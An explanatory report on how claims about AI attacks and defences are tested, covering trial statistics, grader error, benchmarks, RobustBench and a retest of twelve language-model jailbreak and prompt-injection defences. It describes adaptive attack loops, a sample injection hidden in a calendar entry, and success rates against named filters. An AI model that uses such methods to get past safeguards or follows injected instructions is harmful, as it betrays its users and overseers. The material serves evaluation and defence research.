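# Benchmarks and replication as checks on AI security research claims

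## What it means to check a claim about AI security

AI security is the study of how people can deliberately make AI systems misbehave, and how to stop them. These systems include image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and language models, which read and write text and can also send emails or run code. Universities, AI companies and security vendors publish results in the field. Most of these are claims that an attack works, that a defence works, or that a piece of software has a flaw (or that an AI model can find such flaws).

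Outsiders check claims about AI security by repeating experiments, attacking published defences again, and putting rival products through a common test. How much a check can establish depends on the claim, because claims about experimental results, defences and products need different evidence.

### Proving an attack and proving a defence

The claim that an attack is possible is the easiest to prove. For example, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. If a researcher enters the input and the model gives that help, the attack is possible, even if later attempts fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the "existence proof" use of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One transcript is enough to show that a jailbreak worked on one model on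 one day, but to show that it works on most models most of the time, researchers need to count how often it succeeds across many models and attempts.

A claim that a defence works covers every attack of the relevant kind, including those nobody has written yet, so even a long list of failed attacks leaves others untried. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued more generally that observing a system fail can show it is insecure, but no observation can show it is secure, because it may have flaws nobody has found. Mathematical proof gives only limited help because it relies on assumptions about what an attacker cannot do, for instance that some computation is too hard, and its guarantee does not hold against an attacker who can do it.

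Herley also concluded that nobody can refute the claim that a defence is *necessary*, meaning that everyone without it is unsafe, because an uneventful year may only mean that the attack has not come yet. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not prove that the password was safe.

A researcher can show that a particular flaw exists by triggering it once. But one discovery is weak evidence that an AI model is good at finding flaws. A reader would also want to know how many programs the model examined, how many of its reports were false alarms, how much a human helped, and whether its training data already described the flaws.

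### Threat models and adaptive attacks

No defence stops an attacker who can do anything at all, such as rewriting the model's internal parameters. A defence claim therefore needs a threat model: a statement of what the attacker knows, may change, may spend and wants to achieve. For an assistant that reads a user's email, the threat model might say that the attacker can send the user messages, cannot see inside the model, may try a thousand times, and wants the assistant to forward private files. (This would be a prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes.)

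Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defence claim made without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If a defence for an image classifier is claimed to withstand changes up to a stated size, an attack that makes larger changes does not refute that claim, though it may reveal something about the defence's practical value.

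Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 text. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, as long as it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Assumptions about the attacker's money and computing time vary more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave their attackers ample computing power, on the grounds that the test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of resources. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

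Many published tests are weaker than this. In a static test, the tester uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. A developer might collect 500 published jailbreaks, run them through a new filter and report how many got past. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence, for example by learning which words the filter looks for and rephrasing the request without them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence, limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

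Static tests mislead because they use old attacks that were tuned against old defences. These attacks may fail against a new defence for some incidental reason that a small adjustment would overcome. Carlini and colleagues considered surviving such tests necessary, but of "very limited utility" as evidence. Random testing can also mislead. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may go straight to it.

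*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which documents attacks on thirteen defences, treats a successful adaptive attack as evidence that the defence's original evaluation was inadequate. The underlying technique may still have some merit, but its supporters would need a stronger test to show it.

### Zero failures in a hundred trials

Suppose that a developer runs one kind of attack against a defence 100 times, with each trial independent of the others, and the defence fails in none of them. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. At a true rate of 1%, a clean run of 100 would turn up 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 2% it would turn up 13% of the time. The usual convention is to find the failure rate *p* at which a clean run becomes a one-in-twenty event:

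(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The 95% upper bound is thus about 3%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the general formula, 1 − α^(1/*n*), for small medical trials, where people may wrongly conclude that a treatment is harmless because none of the few patients came to harm. A 3% failure rate would be worrying in security, because an attacker with 100 independent tries would get through at least once about 95% of the time.

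More trials shrink the bound slowly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, calculates that it takes 299 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

It also matters a lot whether the trials are independent. Test authors often write prompts in families, as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculated that 100 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide only about as much information as 29 independent prompts. Similarly, 100 attempts by a human expert count as a single trial if each attempt builds on the last.

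Even if an attack fails in all 100 trials, the result covers only the attack that the developer ran. A different attack might succeed every time. Kaur showed formally that finding no failures on inputs from one source puts no upper bound on the failure rate for inputs from another source, unless some further argument links the two.

The attack also has to be capable of succeeding. If it fails against an undefended model too, its failure against the defended one is not evidence about the defence. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model already known to be vulnerable and reporting how often it works. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones is very informative when it fails. On Kaur's illustrative figures, one failed campaign of that sort provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed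 list used to look for a one-in-a-thousand failure. That is a good statistical reason to prefer a few skilled, adaptive campaigns to a longer list.

Clean results still have value, and Kaur wrote partly against critics who call them worthless. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that result favours a true rate of one harmful answer in 200 over one in 100 by a factor of about 14. It favours one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. Fixed lists of prompts can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which include the catastrophic cases that worry people most.

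### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which somebody judges an attack to have worked. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 harmful requests, the rate is 30%. Counting attempts and counting targets give different figures when an attacker gets many tries at each target, because a target counts as hit if any one of those tries works.

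The judge is usually an automated grader, often a second language model, that checks each answer to determine whether the attack succeeded. The simplest graders search for set phrases, so they might count an answer that opens with an apology as a refusal even if harmful help follows.

Graders make mistakes in both directions, and Chouldechova and colleagues showed how the mistakes shift the final figure. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

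TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. It nevertheless reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. The figures follow if the grader catches 90% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failures there, against 76% and 16% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, when only the grader's errors differ.

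Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example from a jailbreak study, in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely and two different graders often marked those answers as harmful. Studies rarely report how accurate their grader is on each model, so readers usually can't correct for these errors.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Scientists use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues reran the code of published security papers. They took their definitions from the US National Academies' 2019 report, *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*.

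*Reproduction* means getting consistent results with the original code, data and set-up. For example, a second team downloads a study's jailbreak prompts and grader, runs them on the same model version, and compares the success rates. Agreement confirms that the original set-up produces the reported result, but it does not rule out error, because a bug in the code will produce the same wrong number for both teams.

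*Replication* means asking the same question again with new data or methods. Here the second team might write its own harmful requests and have people grade the answers. *Generalisation* means that the finding also holds in other settings, such as with another company's model or with requests in another language.

The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, used "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round in its 2016 scheme and changed its definitions in 2020. Older computer science papers may therefore use "replication" for what this report calls "reproduction".

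Olszewski and colleagues note that one failed replication does not prove the original result false. A single success is not proof either, so confidence comes from many attempts. In security, what a replication shows also depends on the type of claim. Failing to replicate an attack may discredit its reported success rate without disproving that the attack once worked. Successfully replicating a defence result can give false comfort, because a team that reruns the original attacks and sees them fail again has confirmed the reported counts but learned nothing about the attacks left out of the original tests.

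### What a shared benchmark adds

A benchmark is a common set of test tasks with a common way of scoring them. HarmBench, for example, contains 400 prompts that researchers use to measure jailbreaks, and AgentDojo tests whether prompt injections can hijack a model that uses software tools. Without a benchmark, each team picks its own targets and grader, so the results are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues found no unified evaluation procedure across the twelve defences they studied, so they followed each original paper's method and warned that the figures were not necessarily comparable across defences. A well-designed benchmark holds the targets, the scoring and the attacker's budget constant, so a gap between two scores is much more likely to reflect a real difference between two attacks or two defences.

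A benchmark that gives every defence the same list of attacks cannot include adaptive attacks, because each of those is designed for one particular defence. A benchmark can require every defence to face an attacker with the same budget, but if it only supplies a shared list of attacks, it is a static test.

A shared test passes its faults on to every study that uses it, so agreeing on a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found that one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven others borderline and two plainly harmless. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a sign of weakness in OpenAI's models.

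Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because questions posted online can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and developers can tune a product to them. The standard solution is a held-out test set, which the organisers keep secret from those they test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme of this kind in 2026, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's trade press report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the questions secret protects against memorisation, but they may still not resemble what real attackers will try.

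A benchmark yields a score, but someone must still decide which score is good enough. A validation framework is a published procedure that sets this threshold and specifies what to test and how to score it. A framework for prompt-injection filters might require 300 independent trials of each of ten named attack types, plus a week of adaptive attacks by outside experts, and fail any product that lets through more than a stated number of attacks. Procedures for AI testing in general are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover red-team or safeguard testing.

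## Defences for image classifiers and the RobustBench leaderboard

The first large body of defence claims in AI security concerned image classifiers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000. Much of this work is now of historical interest, and the newest models on the field's main leaderboard date from 2024. But researchers learned from it how a defence can pass its developers' tests and still fail, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues looked for the same problem in defences for language models.

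### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. An altered picture of a cat might still look like a cat to a person, while the classifier labels it a truck.

Most of the papers used CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, so a computer stores it as 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier ("white-box" access) and lets them change each number by up to 8. Researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so they write this limit, called epsilon (ε), as 8/255.

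Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. For a classifier *f* and *n* test pictures *x*ᵢ with true labels *y*ᵢ:

RA(ε) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ **1**[ *f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here δ is the list of changes, ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When ε = 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

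Nobody can check the condition by trying every change. Each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, so one picture can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a figure with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Testers therefore run an attack *A*, which returns one altered version of each picture, and count how many the classifier still gets right:

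RA(ε) ≤ (1/*n*) × Σᵢ **1**[ *f*(*A*(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ ]

The inequality holds because a classifier that is right about every permitted version of a picture is also right about the one the attack produced, though it may be right about that one and wrong about others. If a paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%, the true value on those pictures is 60% or less, and it may be zero. Adding a second attack, and counting a picture as a failure if either attack works, can never raise the figure. Some researchers instead prove that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer on certain pictures. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the true value.

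### Defences that broke the test

Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change if each number in the picture went up a little. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every number a small step in whichever direction increases the error, pulls back any number that is now more than ε from its original value, and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

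PGD needs a usable gradient to find altered pictures that fool a classifier. If a defence spoils the gradient, PGD fails and the measured robust accuracy goes up, even if the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for this effect in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of the papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and seven of those nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had set.

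Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. One is to add a step that has no useful gradient. "Thermometer encoding" replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so that a small change in the value usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a digit. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% using the inventors' own attack. They then ran a new attack that kept the encoding but treated it as smooth when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

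Another way is to add randomness. One defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was not much use for the next. Its inventors dismissed an attack covering many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over the random choices.

A defence can also process the picture through so many repeated steps that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. PixelDefend used a generative model to "purify" each picture before classification. Its reported accuracy under attack was 46%, which fell to 9% when the attack used an approximate gradient instead.

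The two papers that did not obscure gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and variants of its method have led the field ever since.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a broken attack that a reader can look for. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so if a "black-box" attack, which doesn't look inside the model, does better than a white-box one, the white-box attack is probably broken. This happened in the thermometer paper's own results, where adversarial pictures made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, but the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if accuracy stays above zero in that case, the attack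 isn't working.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Researchers responded to this kind of criticism. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that the share of new defences whose inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and attacked them again. They got past all thirteen, and under attack most of the defended models were no more accurate than a model without the defence.

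Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected, but this result can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail, because they chose papers to illustrate different ideas and dropped near-duplicates. However, they chose the defences before they knew the results and reported on every one. They sent their findings to the inventors before publishing. The inventors accepted that the attacks worked in every case except one, where they did not reply.

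The inventors' adaptive attacks had mostly failed for ordinary reasons. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search would have ended on an image that the classifier still labelled correctly. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only published techniques. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

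### AutoAttack

Few defences will be tested well if good testing requires an expert to study each one by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered an easier test called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing any settings. They argued that every new defence should have to survive AutoAttack, but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

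The choices matter because an inventor who tunes an attack badly, or stops tuning early, makes the defence look stronger than it is. The most important choice in PGD is the step size. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving.

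AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD twice, with two different measures of error. The first is cross-entropy, the usual one, which has a weakness that a defence can exploit by accident. If a classifier multiplies all its internal scores by 1,000, it makes exactly the same decisions, but the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another:

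DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − max *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

Here *z*ᵧ is the score for the correct class, max *z*ᵢ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the result. The standard AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets one wrong class at a time, for up to nine classes.

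The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that will change the model's answer, instead of the worst change within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It makes random changes to the picture, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 tries. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. It uses the same settings for every model.

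Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 models show why they used four attacks. The figures are the percentage of images each model still classified correctly, with ε at or just under 8/255.

| | Adversarial training (Madry) | Neural level sets (Atzmon) | k-winners-take-all (Xiao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
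| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Inventors' own figure | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

On the Madry model, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On the Atzmon model, a tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have measured a robust accuracy of nearly 80%, about twice that measured with the other attacks.

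Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that do not use randomness and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the original paper had obtained with an attack that needed much more computation. AutoAttack also lowered the figures for all nine models tested that do use randomness, seven of them by more than 10 points.

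Most of the drops were modest, and the adversarially trained models typically lost a few points. The severe drops were mainly among more unusual defences, several of which had been reported as more robust than adversarial training but turned out to be much less so. The sample may also give a more favourable picture than the literature as a whole would, since some researchers did not answer Croce and Hein's requests or could not supply a model or code.

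### RobustBench's entry rules

AutoAttack is a static test, so a researcher could design a defence that stops only its four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, addresses this by excluding defences that AutoAttack cannot test properly.

RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers whose answers involve randomness, and classifiers that run an optimisation procedure on each picture before answering. These match the three kinds of spoiled gradient from 2018 fairly closely. Croce and colleagues argue that these designs usually make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. A classifier whose answers to the same picture vary at random also has no single robust accuracy under the formula above.

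Researchers who submit a defence to RobustBench must also have a public paper describing the method and share the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers can list a model temporarily based on the researchers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the model.

RobustBench ranks only defences that can be tested with a standard attack, so first place means first among those defences. Some of the excluded randomised methods come with mathematical guarantees and may be good defences, and Croce and colleagues admit that leaving them out could bias the leaderboard. They chose to rank fewer defences so that the ranking would be reliable, and promised to relax the rules if somebody finds a standard way to test the rest.

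### From 52.4% to 7.4%

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a defence even when the defence follows the rules. Xiao and colleagues published k-winners-take-all at ICLR in 2020, and it was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This deliberately disrupts the gradient, because a tiny change in the image changes which values are kept. Xiao and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

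AutoAttack cut that to 18.5%. As the table above shows, FAB fooled the classifier on no additional pictures, and the most effective of the four attacks was Square Attack, which does not use gradients. This is the same warning sign described in 2018. Croce and colleagues followed it up by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%, which is also only an upper bound.

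After this case, AutoAttack gained an automatic warning. If Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable and in need of an adaptive attack.

To account for later attacks more generally, RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy next to each entry's AutoAttack result. This is the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with any valid attack. Outsiders can submit new attacks, which sometimes change the figure only slightly. On the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the leader's figure from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

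Other corrections change the ranking. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to a classifier after adversarial training. With it, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, using the smooth-gradient trick from 2018, lowered the score to 73.10%. The model scores 73.71% without MeanSparse, so the improvement had come from making AutoAttack less effective, and RobustBench ranks the MeanSparse version second.

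Readers of the leaderboard can still take a figure from the wrong column. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives its robust accuracy as 75.28%.

### The best result so far

As of early April 2026, the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255 was that same 73.71%. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which reported 74%, so the retest matched that figure to within rounding. The Madry model from 2018 scores 44%, and the leader in late 2020 scored 65.87%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the best models are often very large ones from industrial labs with big computing budgets, so not all of the rise reflects better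 ideas.

Some evidence also suggests that the top scores are not an artefact of AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested leading RobustBench models with BETA, an attack derived from a different formulation of the problem, and got almost the same figures as AutoAttack.

Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.5% on such pictures, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from the robust models' older or weaker designs. The gap averaged 7.6 points when they were compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

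A perfect score may not be possible. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% as computing power increased. They then showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original class. Robust accuracy is measured on the assumption that no permitted change alters what a picture shows, but this apparently isn't always true at the 8/255 limit. The human study was small, so its 90% estimate is rough.

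### Do small pixel changes resemble real attacks?

Critics object that hardly any real attacker is limited to changing each colour value by 8 steps out of 255. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can crop, rotate or recolour it, or paste something over it, and doesn't need the change to be invisible. These critics argue that the field spent years on a threat model it chose because it was easy to write down.

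Croce and colleagues concede much of this. They call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. It does seem necessary, because a classifier that fails when the attacker may make only tiny changes will also fail when the attacker may make those changes and others. They defend working on the problem because it is well defined and still unsolved, and because the work has helped elsewhere, for example in making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. Those benefits are a reason to do the research, but they don't show that the scores predict how a classifier will fare against a real attacker.

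Robustness to small changes also doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds of change. In a demonstration on the software's download page, Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier, whose robust accuracy is zero, got 74.4% of them right. Three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the types of corruption in that test set. GARD, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aimed to develop defences against a broader range of attacks.

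## Twelve published defences for language models, tested again

Research on defences has since shifted from image classifiers to language models, where inventors usually claim that their defences stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. By 2020, nearly all inventors of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, but most inventors of language-model defences went back to testing with fixed lists of old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which retested twelve language-model defences and was later published at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They got past all twelve, most with an attack success rate above 90%, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

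### A team drawn from rival companies

The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, Northeastern University and a few smaller organisations. Milad Nasr of OpenAI built an attack that learns by trial and error, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic built one that uses gradients, and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind built one that searches through variations. Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie of HackAPrompt ran a contest for human attackers, which they had proposed with Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. Carlini and Tramèr had both worked on the 2020 retest of image defences, and Carlini had also worked on the 2018 one.

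A joint team has resources that a single university rarely has. The trial-and-error attack used a closed-source model with no safety training, which few outsiders could obtain. The members' employers also compete, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the findings in its favour. The attacks worked on agents built on Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, got past Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, and defeated StruQ, a defence that Sitawarin had helped to invent.

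### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting puts markers around text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO uses optimisation to find a prompt that blocks known jailbreaks.

Training defences use examples of attacks to make the model itself more resistant to them. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injections.

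Filtering defences use a separate classifier to block suspicious text entering or leaving the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON treats the text as containing an injection.

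### AgentDojo and the other benchmarks

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Tramèr and others released in 2024. It simulates an assistant that can use tools such as email, a calendar, a bank account and Slack, a workplace chat service. Each test case combines an ordinary task from the user with a hostile one, which the attacker hides in material the assistant will read while doing the user's task. For example, the user might ask who is coming to a meeting, and the calendar entry might contain an instruction to email a stranger.

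AgentDojo's software then checks whether the assistant carried out the hostile task. This avoids most of the difficulty of grading harmful answers, because the software only has to check whether, for example, an email was sent. The check was still occasionally wrong, and human judges settled the appeals in the contest.

Researchers can add their own attacks to AgentDojo, but its built-in attacks are static. Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workplace suites. They left out the banking suite because they considered it less realistic.

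For the other four defences, they followed the original papers. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on HarmBench's harmful requests, and StruQ on everyday instructions where the attacker tries to make the model print a set phrase. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different text-classification task from the one it was given, such as sentiment analysis instead of spam detection.

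### Propose, score, select, update

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them and uses the most promising to guide the next round. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the version of the loop they thought most likely to beat it.

Carlini's gradient attack estimates which changes of wording would bring the model closer to complying. The team considers such attacks unreliable on text and used this one only against RPO.

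In Nasr's version, an attacking model gets five tries per session at a target and receives the defended system's response after each try. After 32 sessions, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the attacking model to produce more texts like the successful ones.

Sitawarin's search keeps a pool of earlier attempts. A language model reads a sample of them with their scores and writes eight variations, for up to 800 tries in all. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of success or failure alone would not show which failed attempts came close.

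More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. The challenges were built from AgentDojo and covered ten models and five defences. Contestants could watch the assistant's actions as it worked. Shorter attacks earned more points, which gave people a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers exploit flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed little about how well the defence worked.

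### What the attacks achieved

The table shows AgentDojo results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant's model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Data Sentinel, which was tested on a different benchmark, is included for comparison. The earlier figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their inventors. The other earlier figures are the success rates that Nasr and colleagues measured with AgentDojo's default attack.

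| Defence | Type | Earlier attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% (inventors) | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filtering | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% | 72% |
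| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Near 0% (inventors) | Bypassed in every case | Not measured |

The remaining three defences did no better. The trial-and-error attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO.

PIGuard is the clearest exception to the 90% figure, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence and 95% when it had the full details. Data Sentinel's result isn't directly comparable, because its inventors also required the attacker to get the substitute task right. The attack did so with over 80% accuracy,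 about the same as against an undefended model.

Results also varied with the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded against 47% to 81% of targets, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise those figures, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, yet Spotlighting lowered the success rate on that model from 75% to 47%. That drop is too large to ignore, though it may be partly luck, because they ran each search only once and results vary a lot between runs.

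### Why the default attack made defences look strong

AgentDojo's default attack is a single template that presents the hostile task as an important instruction. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack worked 30% of the time without a defence, and PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely. A developer who ran only that test could reasonably have concluded that these defences worked.

In other cases the defence had little to do with the low score. The default attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored a 0% attack success rate. Kaur warned about this lack of a positive control. Spotlighting's best static result, 1%, came from combining it with MetaSecAlign, which alone held the rate to 5%.

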